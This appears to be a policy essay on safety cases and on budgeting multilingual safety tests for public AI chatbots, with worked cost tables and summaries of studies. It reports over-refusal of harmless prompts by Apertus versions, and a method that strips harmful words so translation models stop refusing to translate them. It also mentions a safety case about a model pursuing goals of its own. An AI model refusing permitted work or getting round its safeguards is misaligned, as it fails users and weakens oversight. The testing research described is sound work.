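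Railways had similar problems. Haddon-Cave recalls the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Some critics think the method encourages this behaviour. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so, and gives the Nimrod as an example. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson makes a related criticism, that companies prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that the requirements were neither cheap nor easy to meet, and that they make operators take much more responsibility for managing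 risk. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Safety Cases*, a research paper on the method, leaves open which studies could show whether safety cases work, and under what circumstances.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also agreed with Tim Kelly, a specialist at the University of York, that a safety case needs someone skilled enough to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it, and that the challenger is too often missing.

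An independent challenger also needs access to the system, time to run new tests, and a duty to look for reasons to reject the case. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the inquiry found that neither QinetiQ nor the ministry had asked intelligent enough questions. OpenAI's guidelines include a place for dissent, but the senior managers who review the case work for the company. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a stronger arrangement, used for a private developer's case that its model was unlikely to cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Another group wrote its own fact check and review, disagreed on some details, and agreed that the risk was very low.

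The welfare agency could ask the national ombudsman to organise such a challenge, with a budget that the agency doesn't control. Benefits advisers, security researchers and speakers of each of the four languages would get the draft case and a working copy of the assistant some weeks before launch. They would try to produce the findings in the last column of the table, look for hazards that the table omits, and publish their objections next to the agency's replies.

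They should find at least one omission. A benefits adviser would probably ask what happens when a man whose payments have just stopped tells the assistant that he wants to die. None of the five hazards covers this case, and the agency could meet every threshold in the table without knowing how the assistant would reply.

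## How a cost target limits testing: a worked budget

The welfare agency's safety case requires 4,000 graded answers, a security firm and a red team. India's price target of less than ₹100 an hour for a subsidised chip covers only computing. A step-by-step budget for a test plan shows that computing is a small part of the total cost.

### The size of the test

Suppose the government wants to check how one chatbot handles harmful requests in English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, across the 12 hazards that AILuminate uses. That makes 23 × 12 = 276 combinations of language and hazard. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 1%, testers need 299 independent prompts without a failure. The full test therefore needs

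276 × 299 = 82,524 prompts.

Few models would pass it on the first attempt. A model that failed on only 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have at least one failure in about 71 of the 276 combinations, and the testers would have to write more prompts for those. With so many combinations, some would also pass by luck. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 14 would pass this way.

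Spreading 299 prompts per language over the 12 hazards would cut the total to 6,877, but each hazard would then get only about 25 prompts per language. Passing all 25 would rule out only failure rates above about 11%. A model could answer 1 in 15 requests about self-harm in Tamil and still have an average failure rate of about 0.6% in that language, if it handled the other 11 hazards perfectly.

### The price of each task

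If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, answering all 82,524 prompts takes about 23 chip-hours. At ₹100 an hour, that costs about ₹2,300. A published figure suggests that this is realistic. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reports a cost of $5.35 for 16,564 answers from eight commercial and open-weight models. At the same average price, 82,524 answers would cost about $27, which is also roughly ₹2,300.

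The other tasks need people. In the table, fluent speakers earn ₹500 an hour and red-team experts ₹2,000. These wages are assumptions, as are all the times and token counts.

| Task | Assumptions | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the chatbot | 1,000 tokens per answer | 23 chip-hours | ₹2,300 |
| Automated grading | 2,000 tokens per answer | 46 chip-hours | ₹4,600 |
| Writing prompts | 15 minutes each | 20,631 hours | ₹10.3 million |
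| Reviewing prompts | 3 minutes each, by a second speaker | 4,126 hours | ₹2.1 million |
| Checking the automated grades | 400 answers per language, 3 minutes each | 460 hours | ₹230,000 |
| Red teaming | Two experts per language for ten eight-hour days | 3,680 hours | ₹7.4 million |
| Total | | 69 chip-hours and 28,897 working hours | ₹20 million |

The budget totals ₹20 million (₹2 crore, or about $230,000). The working hours equal a year's work for 16 people. Computing accounts for about ₹1 in every ₹2,900.

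A real budget would be larger, because this plan leaves out attacks on the servers, weapons specialists, managers, and support for staff who spend months writing about suicide and abuse. Even so, ₹2 crore is less than 1% of the public support that Sarvam received. A government that can afford to train a model can also pay for this test, but a target for the price of a chip-hour doesn't give anyone a reason to budget for it.

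### What changes the total

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the plan | New total |
|---|---|
| Chips cost ₹250 an hour | ₹2.00 crore |
| The chatbot reasons at length, using 20,000 tokens per answer | ₹2.00 crore |
| People grade every answer | ₹2.18 crore |
| Each prompt takes 5 minutes to write | ₹1.31 crore |
| Each prompt takes 30 minutes to write | ₹3.03 crore |
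| All wages double | ₹3.99 crore |
| The test has to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% | ₹13.2 crore |

Cheaper computing would barely reduce the total cost. Free chips from the government would save the testers about ₹6,900, enough to pay one prompt writer for 14 hours. The standard of proof affects the cost far more, because a limit of 0.1% needs ten times as many prompts.

Computing is a bigger obstacle in countries without subsidised chips. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little data pay more for each unit of useful output, and that exchange-rate changes add to the problem because providers charge in dollars. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

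Agent tests also cost more to run, because an agent may call the model dozens of times for each task. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes stopping such tests early, says one pass of an agent benchmark costs a few hundred dollars for a leading model. The choice of model can affect the cost even more than the choice of test. In April 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would cost $197.14 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1.

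### Rising costs at the frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts from benchmark runs with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model available at the time on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

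The three benchmarks cover science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, so the figures may not hold for safety tests. The figures also depend on only five to seven record-setting models to represent the frontier on each benchmark.

For a modest public model, the falling trend is probably the relevant one, and the ₹2,300 the plan sets aside for the chatbot's answers should shrink. A government that tried to keep up with the frontier could face a much larger bill. If the cost of the answers rose 18-fold every year, it would reach about ₹1.3 crore after three years, more than the cost of writing all the prompts. If it rose 3-fold a year, it would reach only about ₹62,000. A budget for a small chatbot can therefore safely assume cheap computing today, but that assumption won't hold for every future public model.

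### The labour behind one new language

Albanian has about 7.5 million speakers. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) describe what they believe is the first safety test for the language, a set of 2,951 prompts in 11 categories, including self-harm, radicalisation and dangerous health advice.

An Albanian speaker wrote the prompts directly in Albanian, instead of translating English ones, so that they would resemble what people type. Some are written as if by a vulnerable teenager, others as if by a criminal. The prompts are short, averaging 8.7 tokens. Each had to fit clearly into one category and not repeat another prompt, and a project manager reviewed them all.

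Zaghouani and colleagues don't report how many hours this took or what it cost. At 15 minutes a prompt, the writing would take 738 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Prompts this short may take less time, but even at 5 minutes each, the writing would take about six weeks, not counting review.

Even this effort falls short of the Indian plan, which needs 3,588 prompts per language. Only four of the 11 Albanian categories have at least 299 prompts. The smallest have 200, so a test with no failures in one of them would show that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

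The prompts are also all in standard Albanian. Zaghouani and colleagues consider the missing dialects and slang a significant gap, because people often express harmful ideas in informal language. Covering both main dialects would require even more writers. The method is impractical for a model with as many languages as Apertus, because writing 3,588 prompts in each of 1,811 languages would take about 900 people a full year.

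### Smaller samples and simpler scoring

Developers who are short of money or time can run part of a test. The team behind the first Apertus used a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts to test for toxic text. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) puts the full set at about 100,000 prompts, so the sample had roughly 10,000. The team also replaced the usual toxicity classifier, an online service, with one it could run on its own machines. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the result "cannot be directly compared" with results from the standard benchmark.

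The smaller sample did little harm by itself. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error around the reported rate of 0.2% is only about 0.1 percentage points. Changes to the scoring matter more. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the standard method, in which the model continues each prompt 25 times and one measure is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation. A model with a 0.2% chance of producing toxic text on each attempt would do so at least once in 25 attempts about 4.9% of the time. If the Apertus figure comes from one attempt per prompt, a reader who compared it with a standard result would think the model far safer than it is.

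The shortcut also saved little computing compared with the project's total. At 100 tokens each, the 2.5 million continuations in the standard method would take about 69 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, while the main training run took around 6 million. A quick version makes sense for repeated testing during development, but the team could still have run the full version once on the finished model.

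The developers of Teuken, the German public model, made similar cuts. They used the small version of PolyGloToxicityPrompts, whose full set has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and tried each prompt once. Teuken had the lowest toxicity rate in their comparison, and *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) calls it "a top choice for safety-focused applications". But in the Apertus team's later HarmBench comparison, a version of Teuken complied with more than half of the direct requests. The toxicity test measured whether the model produced offensive text, which is weak evidence of whether it would help a criminal.

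### Translated prompts

Translation offers the largest saving in the Indian plan. If people wrote only the English prompts, software translated them, and a fluent speaker spent three minutes checking each translation, the plan would need about 19,700 fewer hours. That would save almost ₹1 crore, or half the total.

Translated prompts can reveal unsafe answers that testing in English alone misses. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B that took two hours on one laptop. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but it gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 machine-translated prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba and Tagalog. A very cheap test can therefore disprove a claim that a model is equally safe in every language, but it can't prove one, because even a clean run of 75 prompts would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 4%.

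Translation misses harms that depend on local knowledge, such as an insult that only one community would recognise. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, call recruiting native speakers "costly and slow" and try to automate the work. Their software removes the harmful words from an English prompt, translates the harmless frame, and fills the gaps with new harmful terms. Removing the harmful words first helps because translation models often refuse to translate harmful requests. A second version uses local groups, events or places where they fit.

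They tested the method with 500 English prompts and versions of them in 44 languages. Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of the original prompts, 14.2% of the translated ones and 9.3% of the localised ones. The localised prompts still exposed some failures that the translated ones missed. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, failed most often on the English originals, so a developer can't predict how translation will affect one model from another model's results.

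The method produces many prompts but much less independent evidence. A second set contains 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, all derived from 200 English ones. Each language therefore has only 200 underlying requests across all hazards, fewer than the Indian plan needs for a single hazard.

People also checked only a small part of the output. Safety experts made 600 judgements in 11 of the languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels on prompts, but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A ministry could use this software to draft prompts cheaply, as long as it still paid fluent speakers to correct them.

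### Automated graders and one-off tests

Automated grading costs ₹4,600 in the Indian plan, while paying people to grade every answer would cost about ₹2.1 million. But the automated grader makes mistakes. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of one native speaker per language, on 400 answers in each language. On a five-point scale, the model and the speaker gave the same grade to 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. Some disagreements may be one-point differences that wouldn't change the verdict. Still, automated grading is a rough way to confirm a failure rate below 1%.

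Suppose the grader misses half of the harmful answers and flags none in a run of 299 prompts. The testers can then conclude only that the true failure rate is below about 2%. They could bring that limit back down to 1% by doubling the number of prompts, which would take about 75 hours of writing for each combination of language and hazard, or by paying someone to read all 299 answers, which would take about 15 hours. A ministry that has paid for good prompts therefore has little reason to economise on grading.

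Public developers also save money by asking colleagues to help with testing. Xu and colleagues report that when the Apertus team compared version 1.5's translations with those of other models, the human raters were the authors and people in their professional network. The raters didn't know which model had produced which translation, so they could not easily favour their own. This is harder to do for safety testing, where a ministry may need hundreds of hours from speakers of a language that nobody on the team knows.

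Testing a model only once, at its release, is another common way to save money, but it saves little. Rerunning the Indian prompts on a new version, with automated grading and the same human checks, would cost about ₹237,000. That is less than 2% of the cost of the first test, excluding red teaming, because the prompts already exist.

Test results can change greatly between versions of the same model. In the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the first 8-billion-parameter Apertus gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of translated harmful prompts and refused 12.2% of harmless ones. Version 1.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of the harmful prompts but refused 29.6% of the harmless ones. A ministry that upgraded without retesting would have had the wrong figures for both rates.

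Old prompts lose value, since a developer may train its model on the ones it failed. Red teams also have to start again with each version, which costs ₹7.4 million in this plan. A ministry might rerun the prompts after every update and use the red team only for major ones.

### A framework that leaves testing unpriced

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes for governments deciding whether to pay for a model of their own. A government can buy access to a commercial model, build one (from scratch or by adapting an open model), or combine the two, for example by connecting a purchased model to government documents. The paper was written partly by people who helped to build Apertus or SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

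They then compare the routes from seven perspectives:

- control over the technology
- privacy, safety and security
- cost
- effects on the economy and the region
- available talent, hardware and energy
- fit with national languages, culture and law
- how costs and abilities may change

They don't recommend one route for every country or use. A government might buy a model for routine office work and build one for a language that companies neglect. It might also buy now and build later, when training is cheaper and local staff have more experience.

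Lu and colleagues call red teaming essential and warn that adapting test questions to a country "requires extensive human expertise". SEA-LION's developers found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to create their own. Lu and colleagues also see a circular problem in using AI models as graders, presumably because a model that is weak in Khmer can't reliably judge answers in Khmer.

Yet testing hardly appears in their discussion of cost. For building a model, they list chips, data, experts, energy, maintenance and failed experiments. For buying one, they mention security reviews but not tests in the country's languages, although a purchased model needs those tests as much as one built domestically. When they discuss which costs governments underestimate, they name the software needed for large training runs.

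Their table of published training costs shows the same imbalance and has no column for testing. DeepSeek V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, and Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, cost about $2.75 million. These figures usually cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as that run. The Indian test plan would add about 4% to DeepSeek's figure and 8% to Olmo's, though the plan's wages are much lower than American ones.

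Published budgets for public oversight, such as the American testing centre's $10 million a year, cover research and staff as well as tests, so they are not directly comparable. A large budget also does not guarantee a good test, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

### Low-risk models and public reliance

Some people would reasonably object that ₹2 crore is excessive for a modest model. Lu and colleagues say that riskier uses need stricter safeguards and outside audits, which implies that safer uses need less. A library chatbot in two languages with only three relevant hazards would need 1,794 prompts, which would cost about ₹224,000 to write. Requiring tests for all 276 combinations could stop small teams from building useful services.

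The opposing view is that people rely on a public service because the government stands behind it, so it should meet a higher standard. Scale strengthens this argument. At a failure rate of 1%, a public service that gives 10 million answers a year produces 100,000 failures, while a private app that gives 10,000 produces 100.

New York City's experience supports this view. According to Lu and colleagues, the city spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions, then shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. The risk was bad legal advice, not help with building weapons. Writing 299 realistic legal questions and grading the answers would take about 90 hours at the speeds in the Indian plan, and perhaps several times that with lawyers as graders. Even the longer test would have cost little compared with the chatbot.

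The two views concern different hazards, so they conflict less than they seem to. As in the welfare agency's safety case, a model's limited ability can justify spending less on tests for weapons and hacking, but not on tests for wrong advice. Testing also costs less per user when more people use the model. If 10 million people use the Indian chatbot, the whole plan costs ₹2 per person.

### Protecting the testing budget

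A government could reserve a fixed share of each grant for testing. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common way to test agents, repeats an estimate that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of an organisation's spending on running language models. The estimate is second-hand and concerns agents in daily use, so it's a weak basis for setting that share.

The reserve should depend on the number of languages and hazards a service has to cover, not on the cost of training. One percent of Sarvam's support would cover the whole Indian plan. But SEA-LION's developers adapted a 9-billion-parameter model from Google with only 1,350 chip-hours, which would cost ₹135,000 at the Indian price. Even 15% of that would pay for only about 160 prompts, although adapted models need testing as much as any other.

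Sharing a test set would reduce the largest cost, which is writing and reviewing prompts. If India's twelve funded teams used one set, each would pay about ₹1 million for this work instead of ₹12.4 million. Their results would also be comparable, unlike those they have published so far. An outside body would have to keep part of the set secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, and replace it regularly. Any hazard the set omitted would go untested in all twelve models.

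Tying payment to test results would give developers a reason to finish the tests, but a team that loses money for a bad score also has a reason to tune its model to the test or argue for easier questions. Paying teams when they publish their results, whatever the score, rewards honesty instead. A separate rule could then set the minimum score a model needs to enter public service. Neither rule helps a small team that can't afford the tests.

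The three remedies work best together. The government would pay for the shared prompts, include money for red teaming and human checks in each grant, and make the last payment only after the results were public. Suppose all twelve Indian teams offered a chatbot in all 23 languages, which is more than they plan to do. One shared set of prompts, plus a separate red team and checks for each chatbot, would cost about ₹10.4 crore, or 0.1% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.
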